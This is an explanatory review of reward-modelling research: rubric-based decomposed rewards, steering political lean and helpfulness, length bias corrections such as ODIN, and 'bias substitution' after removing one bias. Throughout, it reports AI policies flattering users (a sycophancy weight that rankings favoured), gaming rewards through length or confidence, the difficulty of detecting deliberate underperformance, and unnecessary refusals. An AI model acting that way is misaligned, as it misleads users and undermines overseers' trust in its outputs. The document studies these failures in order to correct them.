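Opposite behaviors get separate items to keep each item coherent and monotonic. An early version of the rubric had one item for political balance. Suppose such an item ran from −4 for a purely liberal argument to 4 for a purely conservative one. A response that argued both sides fully would score 0, and so would one that avoided the subject. With one item per side, each from 0 to 4, these responses would score (4, 4) and (0, 0). A developer can then encourage fuller debate by raising both weights, or shift the political lean by raising one and lowering the other.

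The rubric also scores excessively harsh and excessively soft feedback separately, so penalizing both favors feedback between the two. On a single scale from harsh to soft, any nonzero weight would push the policy toward one end, as NVIDIA's fixed penalty on verbosity does.

GPT-5.4 mini repeatedly scored the same responses from HH-RLHF to find unreliable items, and other AI agents rewrote the items whose scores were inconsistent or seemed to miss the intended behavior. Gaebler and colleagues dropped some behaviors, such as deliberate underperformance, because no one can detect them from a single response without knowing what the model can do. The graders and editors were all language models, so a misunderstanding they shared could go uncorrected in every round.

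The experiments used 89 of the 329 items. An item was included if the researchers planned to reweight it or if its scores had an entropy of at least 0.47 bits in at least one experiment. A yes-or-no item that applies to 10% of responses has an entropy of 0.47 bits. Leaving out the other 240 items saves a lot of grading, but it gives them no weight in the reward. A behavior that is rare among the candidate responses could therefore become common after training without affecting the reward. Gaebler and colleagues warn that optimization pressure may also shift to omitted behaviors.

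### Scoring against an altered prompt

Some behaviors don't show in a single response. Praise for a poem may be sincere, and a low rating for a female job applicant may reflect her qualifications. The first version of the sycophancy item looked for features such as praise, so a penalty on it would also have discouraged praise that the work deserved. Gaebler and colleagues replaced it with a comparison:

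1. A grader rewrites the prompt to remove the user's opinion, or a person's name and pronouns, while keeping everything relevant to the task.
2. The model under test answers the rewritten prompt without seeing the original.
3. The grader compares the substance of the two responses, ignoring tone and length, and scores the difference from 0 to 4.

The grader records only the size of the difference for discrimination, but for sycophancy it also records the direction. Suppose a model rates an essay 3 out of 5 when the prompt contains no opinion, but 4 when the user says they love it. The rating moved toward what the user wanted to hear, so it scores about 2 for sycophancy. If the model had instead rated the essay 2 after the user praised it, that would count toward "performative independence", an item for models that move away from the user's view.

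The grader edits the prompt to find out what influences the policy. RATE also uses controlled rewrites, but it edits the response to find out what a reward model rewards.

Each comparison uses one fresh reply, which adds noise. If a model rates an essay 3 half the time and 4 the other half, whatever the user thinks, a rating of 4 will differ from the fresh reply in half the comparisons. Averaging over several fresh replies would reduce this error but take more compute.

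### Baseline weights from model-made rankings

Gaebler and colleagues ran the experiments with four kinds of prompt on three small open models from 2025: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model scored candidate responses on the 89 items, ranked the responses and was then fine-tuned on those the reward selected.

| Prompts | Candidates per prompt | Test outside the training domain |
| --- | --- | --- |
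| Political questions | 9 | Seven other issue areas |
| Harmful requests | 4 | Other categories of harm |
| Feedback on poems and math solutions | 5 | Feedback on arguments |
| Job recommendations | 2 | Movie recommendations |

To rank the candidates, the model read the whole constitution and picked the response that best followed it, then the best of those that remained, and so on. The Plackett-Luce model turns such rankings into rewards. At each step, the probability of picking response y from the set S of remaining responses is

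exp(r(x, y)) / Σ exp(r(x, y′)), summed over every y′ in S

With two responses left, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. If three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the model ranks the highest-reward response first with probability 0.67 and then the other two in the right order with probability 0.73, so the full ranking has probability 0.49.

The reward is a weighted sum of the 89 scores, with the same weights for every prompt. The fit used 200 prompts of each kind, which gives 800 rankings, or about 3,200 separate choices. That is a reasonable amount of data for 89 weights, although the fit can still divide weight arbitrarily among correlated items, as in HelpSteer2.

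As a check, Gaebler and colleagues compared the fitted rewards with five single-score reward models. On harmful requests, the rewards fitted for Gemma and Qwen agreed with those models about as well as the models agreed with each other. The reward for GPT-OSS had rank correlations of only 0.35 to 0.45 with them, and agreement was lower on the other prompts. Higher agreement wouldn't necessarily be better, because single-score reward models can be biased themselves. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five high-quality reward models, including the best available, and still found biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence.

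A more serious concern is that one model supplied both the scores and the rankings, so the fitted weights can't reveal a mistake that affects both. For example, Hosking and colleagues found that human raters tend to overlook errors in confident answers, and the model may do the same.

### Selecting responses with the edited reward

Once the baseline weights are fixed, a developer edits some of them and picks the highest-scoring candidate for each of 1,000 new prompts of each kind:

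y*(x) = the candidate y with the highest Σₖ βₖ · cₖ(x, y)

where βₖ is the edited weight on item k. The model then learns to imitate the selected responses through ordinary fine-tuning. The item scores stay the same under every weighting, so a new setting requires no new grading. The prompts, candidates and training settings stay the same too, which means that the selected responses are the only planned difference between two fine-tuned models. Gaebler and colleagues trained one model per setting, so their confidence intervals leave out random variation between training runs.

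The edited reward for political lean and helpfulness is

r′ = r₀ + (β_lean / 2) · σ_pol · (c_right − c_left) + β_help · σ_harm · (sum of four helpfulness scores)

Here r₀ is the baseline reward, c_right and c_left score conservative and liberal argument, and σ_pol and σ_harm are the standard deviations of the baseline reward among candidates for political questions and harmful requests. If one answer scores 3 for conservative argument and 1 for liberal argument, and another has the scores reversed, setting β_lean = 1 raises the conservative answer's reward by one standard deviation and lowers the liberal one's by the same amount. This gap of two standard deviations would outweigh most differences in the baseline reward. The settings went up to 3 in either direction, and then to infinity, where the most one-sided candidate always wins and the rest of the reward only breaks ties.

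The candidate responses make steering easier because the researchers asked each model for specific kinds of answer, such as one with a modest progressive argument and a strong conservative one. A higher weight on conservative argument is then almost certain to select more conservative responses. The experiment mainly tests how fine-tuning on those responses affects the model's answers to new questions and its other behaviors.

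Using a fixed set of candidates also protects against reward hacking, because the policy imitates one of at most nine existing responses and never searches for new ones that exploit the grader's errors. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking could appear under on-policy training, which scores the policy's own responses as it learns.

### Political lean

The political test used questions from a set of 2,000 on 25 issue areas, with left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral wording. A different model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judged whether liberal or conservative Americans would like each response more, on a scale from −3 (liberal) to 3 (conservative). The rubric items instead measure how fully a response argues each side, so the test doesn't simply repeat the training reward.

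As β_lean increased, all three models gave more conservative answers, even on the seven issue areas left out of training, which included abortion, guns, climate and religion. The models covered a range similar to that of a collection of existing open and closed models, and Gemma and Qwen reached or passed both ends of it.

The transfer shows that the models learned more than a list of positions. But political views tend to be correlated, so a model that has learned to give conservative answers about taxes and immigration can easily predict the conservative view on guns. Many attributes don't have such a familiar pattern, and transfer might be weaker for them.

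### Helpfulness and harm

The prompts for the second test came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of response pairs rated for helpfulness and safety. Gaebler and colleagues kept the pairs in which the more helpful response was less safe. They added two more candidates, a softened version of the harmful response and a refusal.

Raising β_help increases the weight on four items, including engagement with the user's final goals and treating the user as an intelligent adult, but leaves the weights on harm unchanged. As β_help rose, all three models became more helpful and also more harmful, including in kinds of harm left out of training, such as psychological manipulation and insults.

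Part of this trade-off is built into the measurements. The helpfulness judge ignores safety, giving 0 to a refusal and 3 to a complete, usable answer. A complete answer to a harmful request also gets the harm judge's top score of 5. The experiment therefore shows that reweighting lets a developer choose a point on the trade-off. Gaebler and colleagues want this kind of control partly to reduce unnecessary refusals without weakening protection against dangerous requests, but the experiment doesn't show that reweighting can do this. Testing that would require safe requests that look dangerous, like those in Mu and colleagues' evaluation.

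When the researchers varied both weights together, political lean had little effect on harmfulness. The reverse was less clean. Higher helpfulness weights made some of the most conservative models more liberal, especially Gemma. Gaebler and colleagues expected some interaction because political content and judgments about harm are related. The arithmetic of the reward could also contribute, because the formula includes both edits when it selects answers to political questions. In this invented example, β_lean is 1, both standard deviations are 1 and the baseline rewards are equal:

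| Answer | Conservative minus liberal score | Sum of helpfulness scores | Added reward, β_help = 0.25 | Added reward, β_help = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-sided conservative | 4 | 6 | 3.50 | 8 |
| Balanced | 0 | 9 | 2.25 | 9 |

With β_lean unchanged, the conservative answer wins at the lower helpfulness weight and the balanced one wins at the higher weight. If this explains the result, higher helpfulness weights should also move the most liberal models toward the center.

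Gaebler and colleagues found little change in general ability on 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 200 prompts from IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions. On IFEval, Gemma generally scored higher than it had before fine-tuning, while Qwen and GPT-OSS scored lower. These differences appeared across the whole range of weights, so the fine-tuning itself is a more likely cause than any particular weighting. With 200 questions and an accuracy of 75%, the 95% confidence interval is about plus or minus 6 percentage points, so these tests could miss a modest loss.

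### A positive weight on sycophancy

In the sycophancy test, a model rates a text from 1 to 5 after the user says they like it, and again after they say they dislike it. The framing gap is the average difference between the two ratings, which is zero for a model that ignores the user's opinion.

The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Gemma's rankings favored sycophancy even though the ranking prompt included the full constitution, which explicitly discourages it. Developers could see this bias in the list of weights, whereas with a single-score reward model they would have had to suspect it and design a test for it.

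Like NVIDIA's penalty on verbosity, the sycophancy weight may partly correct errors in other scores, which could also explain its positive sign. Refitting the model on random subsets of the rankings would at least show whether the sign is stable.

To correct the incentive, Gaebler and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the sycophancy and performative independence scores from the reward. The framing gap fell substantially in all three models, including on arguments, which the training data left out. At the stronger penalties, the gap was smaller than in any of the existing models they tested. Part of the remaining gap probably comes from grading errors, since even under a huge penalty, a sycophantic response will be selected if the grader gives it the lowest sycophancy score.

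The candidates include one response for each rating from 1 to 5. Because this penalty applies to movement in both directions, it favors the rating closest to the one the model gives when it doesn't know the user's opinion. Fine-tuning then trains the model to keep to that rating. This doesn't make the rating more accurate, and a model that overrates every poem by two points could have a framing gap of zero.

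Gaebler and colleagues also fitted a version with sign constraints. Weights had to be zero or more for desirable behaviors and zero or less for undesirable ones, while the weights for the two political argument items could have either sign. The steering results were similar. With sign constraints, developers don't have to spot each bad weight, but the correction is weaker than an explicit penalty. If the rankings favor sycophancy, its constrained weight will usually end up at zero, which removes the reward for sycophancy without discouraging it.

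Refitting under a constraint can also shift part of an attribute's effect to a related attribute. Suppose an unconstrained linear regression gives sycophancy a weight of 0.3 and warmth a weight of 0.5, and sycophancy rises by 0.4 for each extra point of warmth. Refitting with sycophancy's weight held at zero raises warmth's weight to 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.62, so part of the incentive for sycophancy remains in the weight on warmth. Editing sycophancy's weight after the original fit leaves warmth's weight at 0.5.

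### Gender-biased labels

*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) reports that reward models can systematically reward harmful stereotypes, and that prompting them to adopt a group's preferences isn't enough to fix this. Gaebler and colleagues tested whether a rubric could keep such a bias in the labels from reaching the policy.

The model reads a description of a person and recommends one of two jobs, one where at least 90% of workers are women and one where at most 10% are. Each description appears once with a woman's name and once with a man's. The researchers took the model's own preferences and, with probability q, reversed each one that went against the stereotype. The share of preferences that matched the stereotype was 52% to 58% at q = 0, depending on the model, and 100% at q = 1.

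They then fitted the rubric reward to the biased labels and fine-tuned five single-score reward models on the same labels. The four largest had 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Each reward model selected training responses for a policy. As bias in the labels increased, GPT-OSS made substantially more stereotyped recommendations when trained with the single-score models, but the share changed little with the rubric. Gemma and Qwen gave similar results. The bias learned from job recommendations also spread to movie recommendations under the single-score models, but not noticeably under the rubric.

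The way the discrimination item works helps explain this. Suppose the model, when given no name, would recommend that a person become an electrician.

| Name | Recommendation | Matches stereotype | Discrimination score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Woman's | Preschool teacher | Yes | 3 |
| Woman's | Electrician | No | 0 |
| Man's | Preschool teacher | No | 3 |
| Man's | Electrician | Yes | 0 |

Fully biased labels mark the preschool job as better for the woman and the electrician's job as better for the man. A positive weight w on this item predicts the woman's label correctly and the man's incorrectly, and a negative weight does the opposite. The log-likelihood of the two labels is log σ(3w) + log σ(−3w), which is highest at w = 0. The item can detect unequal treatment, but no weight on it can make the model favor the stereotypical job for both people. This may be why the rubric resisted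 the bias equally well with and without sign constraints.

The comparison favors the rubric in one respect. The rubric was fit to 200 biased pairs combined with the unchanged rankings from the other three experiments, so the biased pairs made up only about 6% of the choices. The single-score models trained on 400 pairs, all from the biased task. The extra data would limit how far the biased pairs could shift the weights of items that matter in the other experiments. It wouldn't help with an item that tracked the stereotype and didn't vary in those experiments, because the biased pairs alone would determine that item's weight. Training both kinds of reward model on the same mixture of data would show how much of the difference comes from the rubric itself.

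### Why restricting the features can help

Three of the same researchers, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), had already studied the general problem in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*. They used 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy, each scored by admissions officers on a scale from 4 to 20. They treated these scores as the truth, then created biased labels by adding b points on average to men's scores and subtracting b from women's.

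Suppose a model learns to predict the biased labels perfectly from a set of features R. Its prediction is the expected true score plus the expected bias. The bias depends only on gender, so its expected value is

−b + 2b · π(R)

where π(R) is the probability, given the features, that the applicant is a man. Now change the names, pronouns and other cues in an application from female to male. On average, the prediction changes by

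bias = bias₀ + 2b · (average change in π)

where bias₀ is the change that would occur even with correct labels. The labels can pass on their bias only to the extent that the features reveal gender.

Ordinary text embeddings reveal gender almost completely. Changing the gender cues changed π by 0.912 on average, and bias₀ was −0.67, a slight bias against men. The formula therefore predicts an advantage for men of 1.15 points at b = 1 and 3.89 points at b = 2.5, and the measured bias matched it closely. At b = 2.5, a policy of admitting the top 20% accepted almost no women. Removing names, pronouns and similar cues didn't fully solve the problem, because a model could still guess gender from embeddings of the redacted text, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.81.

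Isley and colleagues then replaced the embeddings with a rubric of 396 measures that admissions staff considered relevant, such as grades in particular courses, work experience and the strength of recommendations. Changing the gender cues then had virtually no effect on predictions. Models with more features predicted the biased labels better, but the rubric model predicted the true scores best. Admissions officers had based their scores almost entirely on the kind of information in the rubric, so the rest of an application added little information about merit but a lot about gender.

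For a reward model, the equivalent question is whether the attribute scores can be used to predict which response the biased rater would favor. Gaebler and colleagues point out that a preference for stereotypes can still influence the reward model if other items correlate with stereotyped recommendations. The graders for 86 of the 89 items see the person's name. If a grader associates preschool teaching with women, it may give that recommendation a higher score for care about the user's situation when the user is a woman, and training on biased labels will then increase the weight on care.

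Labels can also distort the weights on legitimate factors. In Isley and colleagues' example, women are more likely to have done public service, so a model trained on labels biased against women may give public service too little weight. Qualified women then lose out even though no score mentions gender. Leaving out a relevant factor causes a different error, because the model may use gender-related features as a substitute. Isley and colleagues suggest this may explain why the embedding model was biased against men even when the labels were correct. In some medical settings, group membership is useful information that a restricted list of factors would exclude.

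Restricting the reward to rubric items does not protect against a bias that one of the items measures. Gemma's rankings could reward sycophancy directly because the rubric has an item for it, so a developer had to correct that item's weight by hand. The restriction also does not help if the total reward includes an ordinary reward model, as in OpenAI's rule-based system, because that model could learn the stereotype from biased labels.

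## Removing response length from the reward

A developer can measure response length by counting words, whereas Gaebler and colleagues needed a language model to score sycophancy. Length is also the unwanted attribute that researchers have studied most. If developers can remove one attribute from a reward without changing the policy's other behavior, they should be able to do it with length.

### ODIN's two heads

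In 2024, researchers at NVIDIA and the University of Maryland tried to separate length from quality inside the reward model. They used human comparisons from Open Assistant, in which raters chose the longer response in 66% of test pairs. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave the reward model two heads that read the same hidden state, one for quality (r_Q) and one for length (r_L). Three terms make up the training loss:

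- **Ranking:** −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), where r = r_Q + r_L. This is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, applied to the sum of the heads.
- **Length:** |ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L), where L is the number of tokens and ρ is the Pearson correlation across a training batch. It reaches its minimum of −1 when the length head tracks length perfectly and the quality head has no correlation with it.
- **Orthogonality:** |W_Q · W_L|, where W_Q and W_L are the weights of the two heads. This pushes the heads to read different directions in the hidden state.

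A quality head with all its weights at zero would satisfy the last two terms trivially, so the team normalized the weights of both heads. After training, they discarded the length head and trained the policy on r_Q alone.

The length head lets the model account separately for the part of raters' choices that length explains. Nobody labels quality, so the quality head learns whatever else influences those choices, which would include any bias towards confident answers or flattery.

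On test data, the correlation with length almost disappeared, at little cost in accuracy:

| | Ordinary reward model | ODIN's quality head |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rank correlation with length (Kendall's τ) | 0.422 | 0.008 |
| Accuracy, all pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy when the chosen response is longer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy when the rejected response is longer | 39.3% | 45.4% |
| Prefers the longer response | 78% | 73% |

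The last row, which follows from the two above it and the 66% figure, is much less encouraging than the first. Raters preferred the longer response in 66% of pairs. A model with ODIN's accuracy whose mistakes were unrelated to length would score the longer response higher in about 56% of pairs, but ODIN's quality head still does so in 73%.

A near-zero correlation is compatible with this because, like ArmoRM's correction, it is computed across responses to different prompts. Suppose a reward model gives rewards of 0 and 1 to answers of 100 and 200 tokens to an easy question, and −0.25 and 0.75 to answers of 500 and 600 tokens to a hard one. The correlation between reward and length across the four answers is zero, but on each question the longer answer scores one point higher.

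The trained policies did improve. ODIN started from Vicuna-7B and ran two reinforcement learning algorithms with many settings, then used GPT-4 to compare the resulting policies' answers to 300 prompts with the starting model's. Because GPT-4 tends to favor long answers, ODIN compared policies at equal average length. At 210 tokens or more (the starting model averaged 220), its best policies scored higher than the best policies trained on the ordinary reward, even though the ordinary runs had more compute and included two common remedies, a cap on the reward and an explicit penalty on each token. Increasing the KL penalty also limited length, but it kept the policy close to the starting model and lowered its score.

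Eight college students compared policies whose responses had similar average lengths. They preferred ODIN's responses, and by a wider margin when the average length was greater. ODIN policies scored about 34.6% on TruthfulQA, compared with 33.7% to 33.9% for policies trained on the ordinary reward. The team did not measure whether the policies had become more confident or more flattering, and left other kinds of reward hacking to future work.

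### Subtracting one attribute's contribution

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that removing one bias can push a policy towards another. They study a simple correction. Take a fixed test set of responses, measure several attributes φ₁, …, φ_K on each, and fit the reward as a weighted sum of them by linear regression. If gᵢ is the fitted weight on attribute i, the corrected reward is

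r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − gᵢ · φᵢ(x, y)

On the test set, the fitted weight on attribute i is now exactly zero and the other weights are unchanged. ArmoRM corrects for verbosity with a closely related method.

The trained policy can still change in other ways. In an invented example, a reward model gives length a weight of 0.4 and confident tone a weight of 0.3, with both measured in standard deviations. Their correlation in the starting policy's responses is −0.5, because cautious answers need extra words for their qualifications. If both attributes are normally distributed and β = 1, the optimal policy shifts each attribute's average by that attribute's weight plus the correlation times the other attribute's weight.

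| | Original reward | Length removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight on length | 0.4 | 0 |
| Weight on confidence | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Shift in average length | 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.3 = +0.25 | −0.5 × 0.3 = −0.15 |
| Shift in average confidence | 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.4 = +0.10 | +0.30 |

Removing length from the reward leaves the weight on confidence unchanged, but training then raises confidence three times as much. The length reward had encouraged the policy to keep its hedges, and without it nothing offsets the incentive to sound confident.

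Correctness can change for the same reason. If longer responses tend to be more correct, with a correlation of 0.4, removing the weight on length lowers average correctness by 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 standard deviations. In general, an attribute's average changes by −ρ · a/β standard deviations, where a is the weight removed from length and ρ is the attribute's correlation with length in the starting policy's responses.

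Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by comparing the policy trained on the corrected reward with the one trained on the original. They check whether true quality rose or fell, and whether any other spurious attribute (one that true quality doesn't depend on) changed. They call a correction bias substitution if another spurious attribute changes and true quality doesn't improve, and overcorrection if true quality falls and no other spurious attribute changes.

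### Why a fixed test set isn't enough

Their main theorem is that no score on a fixed test set can separate these outcomes, even if the benchmark knows the true quality of every response. The proof is a small construction. The reward is length + confidence + correctness, and true quality is correctness alone. In the test set, the three attributes are uncorrelated. The developer removes length and trains one of four starting policies, which differ only in how the attributes correlate in their own responses. These are the resulting changes with β = 1:

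| Length–confidence correlation | Length–correctness correlation | Change in confidence | Change in correctness | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success, but confidence also rises |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The test responses, the original reward, the corrected reward and the true quality scores are identical in all four rows, so anything calculated from them is identical too, including ranking accuracy, the correlation between reward and length, and accuracy on pairs matched for style. Adding test questions or measuring more attributes on them doesn't help, because the outcome depends on which responses the policy tends to write, and the test set doesn't contain that information.

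(The table reverses the sign of one correlation in the paper's construction, where it is +0.5. With that sign, confidence falls when the developer removes length. The paper still counts this as substitution, because its definition covers any change in another spurious attribute. That stretches the word, since a policy that becomes less verbose and less overconfident has not swapped one bias for another.)

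The theorem does not apply when the test responses are samples from the starting policy and the developer knows β, because the developer can then estimate the trained policy's behavior by weighting each response by exp(r/β). The estimate becomes unreliable when training favors responses that the starting policy rarely produces, which is also when reward hacking is most likely.

A second theorem shows that measuring the trained policies is enough to determine the outcome of the correction. The developer trains one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected reward, then compares their average quality and their average level of each spurious attribute. The theorem is true almost by definition, because those averages define the outcomes. The comparison is difficult in practice because someone has to measure true quality and list the spurious attributes in advance. An average can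 also stay the same while the responses become more extreme in both directions.

Accuracy scores also don't detect changes in the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward doesn't change any rankings, but it has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β. Subtracting an attribute usually changes the scale and can increase it. In one of Lamparth and colleagues' examples, the removed attribute has a weight of 0.5 and correlates negatively with two others that have weights of 1. Removing it raises the standard deviation of the reward from 1.12 to 1.41, because it had been partly cancelling the other two. The policy then trains as if the KL penalty were also about a fifth smaller. Publishing the standard deviation before and after a correction would reveal such changes.

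If removing the attribute's contribution lowers quality, a developer can retrain with only part of it removed. If a partial correction gives better quality than no correction, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction probably removed something useful, such as the detail that makes some long answers better.

### Training with a length penalty

To look for substitution in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt (four here) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward was

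r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens)/100

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They ran 600 training steps with four random seeds for each value. The penalty has the same form as the correction above, but with a coefficient chosen by hand.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
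| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Gives up a correct answer when challenged | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

(The row on separating right from wrong answers gives the area under the ROC curve.)

The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the policy also got many more trivia questions wrong and claimed slightly more confidence in its answers. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed both problems. Training without the penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence, so the penalty caused both changes. The changes at λ = 8 are statistically significant, while those at λ = 4 are mostly too small to distinguish from noise.

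Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimization pressure moving from length to confidence. Reward models tend to score correct answers lower when they contain hedges, and a length penalty adds to the pressure to drop them. The explanation is plausible, but the numbers support only part of it. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, with 0.15 of that increase coming from falling accuracy and just 0.04 from rising confidence. Without that small rise in confidence, the result would count as overcorrection.

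The team did not test whether the reward model gave higher scores to the more confident responses in this experiment, or whether the policy refused more questions. Other attributes may have changed too. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy had found that the same Skywork model favors invented details, which the team did not measure. The accuracy loss also varied a lot, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.52 at λ = 8.

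In the training experiment, sycophancy showed no consistent trend, as measured by how often policies gave up correct answers when challenged. A rise might have been expected from a separate study by Lamparth and colleagues, which looked at 14,375 responses from eight models giving advice to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the user were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after controlling for the model and the prompt, so a length penalty could favor flattery. A correlation between two attributes makes substitution possible, but it doesn't reliably predict which attribute will change.

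The experiment covers one small policy and one set of training prompts, and it adds a penalty to one reward model that outputs a single score. In a fully decomposed reward, a developer could see the weight on confidence and lower it along with the weight on length, if confidence were one of the named attributes. But the developer could not have foreseen the problem from the weights alone, because the weight on confidence stays at 0.3 throughout the two-attribute example.

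The results also cast doubt on some of the evidence for ODIN. MMLU and the version of TruthfulQA that ODIN used are both multiple-choice tests, and here multiple-choice accuracy stayed constant while open-ended accuracy fell. ODIN's policies may not have lost open-ended accuracy, but those two tests could easily have missed it if they did.

### Re-testing published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published length corrections on five reward models, using best-of-N sampling. One, from Huang and colleagues, fits a smooth curve of reward against length across many responses and subtracts it from the reward. The other, from *One Bias After Another*, uses a linear probe to find the direction in the model's hidden state that separates long from short responses to the same prompt, then removes that direction.

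The curve worked well by its own measure, the correlation between reward and length across pooled responses. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the average size of this correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, the four more recent reward models now gave shorter responses higher rewards, and in three of them this correlation was stronger than the original one. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, all five models gave longer responses higher rewards after the correction, and the four recent models did so more strongly than before. These within-prompt correlations matter for best-of-N, which selects among responses to the same prompt.

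The selected responses' length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval fell for two reward models and rose for two others, and their accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points for one model. The team used the same untuned setting for every reward model, as Huang and colleagues had, so tuning the correction for each model might give better results.

The probe did better. On AlpacaEval, it moved the within-prompt correlation towards zero in all five reward models and improved the selected responses in four. This makes sense because the probe learns from responses to the same prompt. Fein and Lamparth also co-wrote the probe paper, so an independent comparison would be useful.

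They then surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning:

- Five show true quality falling in at least one setting, counting the two re-tests above.
- Twelve report that the trained or selected responses improved, but not whether other spurious attributes changed.
- Thirteen don't measure the quality of a policy's responses at all.

None of the 30 measured the resulting policy's confidence. The corrections may still have worked, but their published evidence can't rule out substitution. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing each correction with at least two unrelated starting policies and reporting length, confidence and sycophancy every time. A test that found no substitution would still apply only to the listed attributes. The same goes for any change to a single weight, including Gaebler and colleagues' penalty on sycophancy.

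### Rewarding quality instead of removing biases

The main alternative is to make the reward depend more strongly on what it should, without naming the biases. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Crome, which adds two kinds of synthetic pair to the training data.

To make the first kind, a language model lists the attributes that should determine the quality of an answer to a given question, such as accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make one attribute better or worse while changing as little else as possible. For example, it might take a good explanation of why the sky is blue and replace the physics with something vague. The better version becomes the chosen response.

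The vague version will often be shorter too, so this pair alone could teach the reward model to like length. Crome therefore reuses the two answers with an unrelated prompt, such as how to boil an egg, and labels them a tie. Neither answer is any use there, so the difference in length should earn nothing. The loss for a tie is

−½ · [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

where d is the difference in reward. It is lowest, at 0.69, when d = 0, and rises to 1.13 when d = 2. (The paper's formula for the total loss has an extra minus sign in front of this term, which would push tied answers apart. It is presumably a misprint.)

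Srivastava and colleagues prove that in an idealized setting, the error in the learned reward grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious attributes, so a model could learn to ignore many of them without anyone listing them. The proof assumes that the rewrites are perfect and that changing a quality attribute never changes a spurious one. Length breaks the second assumption, since adding facts usually adds words. The ties are meant to deal with this, but a reward model could satisfy them by detecting that both answers are off-topic, and still favor the longer of two on-topic answers.

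Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, take a different approach, called CARP. They train a small decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from a response. The error s(x, y) is low when the response reflects the prompt closely. The decoder learns from four responses to each prompt, written by different sources, so it should pick up what the responses share instead of the style of any one of them. The reward model then trains with the loss

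−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) + k · (s(x, chosen) − s(x, rejected)))

Here r + k · s must fit the raters' choices, so the learned reward r is roughly the ordinary reward minus k · s. In effect, CARP adds a bonus for relevance to the prompt.

The decoder ranked an original response above a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time. It did no better than chance at ranking responses that people had chosen above those they had rejected. It therefore carries information that the preference labels don't, but it can't distinguish a good answer from a bad one on the same subject.

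Both teams tested Bradley-Terry reward models built on Gemma-2 9B and compared them with RRM, an earlier method that pairs prompts with responses written for other prompts. The training data differ, so the two rows are not directly comparable.

| Method | RewardBench average: ordinary | RRM | New method | Safety: ordinary | RRM | New method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crome | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 | 69.3 | 73.1 | 84.1 |
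| CARP | 83.1 | 84.4 | 85.4 | 89.7 | 81.0 | 88.2 |

Crome also held up better than RRM when the researchers changed the wording or formatting of responses without changing their meaning. Its pairwise version beat RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of change, but its accuracy still fell by 19.8% relative to RewardBench, nearly as much as RRM's 21.5%. Training without the ties gave worse results, which suggests that the ties help.

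RewardBench and the reworded responses are fixed test sets, so results on them can't rule out substitution. Best-of-N results are closer to the evidence that Lamparth and colleagues ask for. When Crome and the ordinary reward model each chose from 32 responses, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 44.8% of cases and the ordinary model's in 21.9%, with the rest tied. But GPT-4 may favor longer responses, and Srivastava and colleagues don't report the length of the chosen ones. They also found that Crome's choices complied with fewer harmful requests than the ordinary model's and refused harmless ones at a similar rate.

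Lu and colleagues do report response length. When choosing from eight responses, CARP cut the average length from 1,667 to 1,611 characters and raised the length-adjusted win rate from 48.3% to 49.9%, while the unadjusted win rate stayed at 41.0%. Their strongest evidence on length comes from rewriting responses to be longer and then shorter again, as RATE does. The ordinary model scored 24.6% and CARP 48.0%, where 50% means indifference to length. CARP also preferred an on-topic long response to an off-topic one 64.2% of the time, up from 50.0%.

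These tests apply only mild optimization pressure, with KL divergences of about 2.5 for best-of-32 sampling and 1.2 for best-of-eight. Neither set of results covers confidence or a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Repeating the length-penalty experiment with Crome or CARP as the reward model and no penalty would show whether they can limit length without the loss of accuracy.

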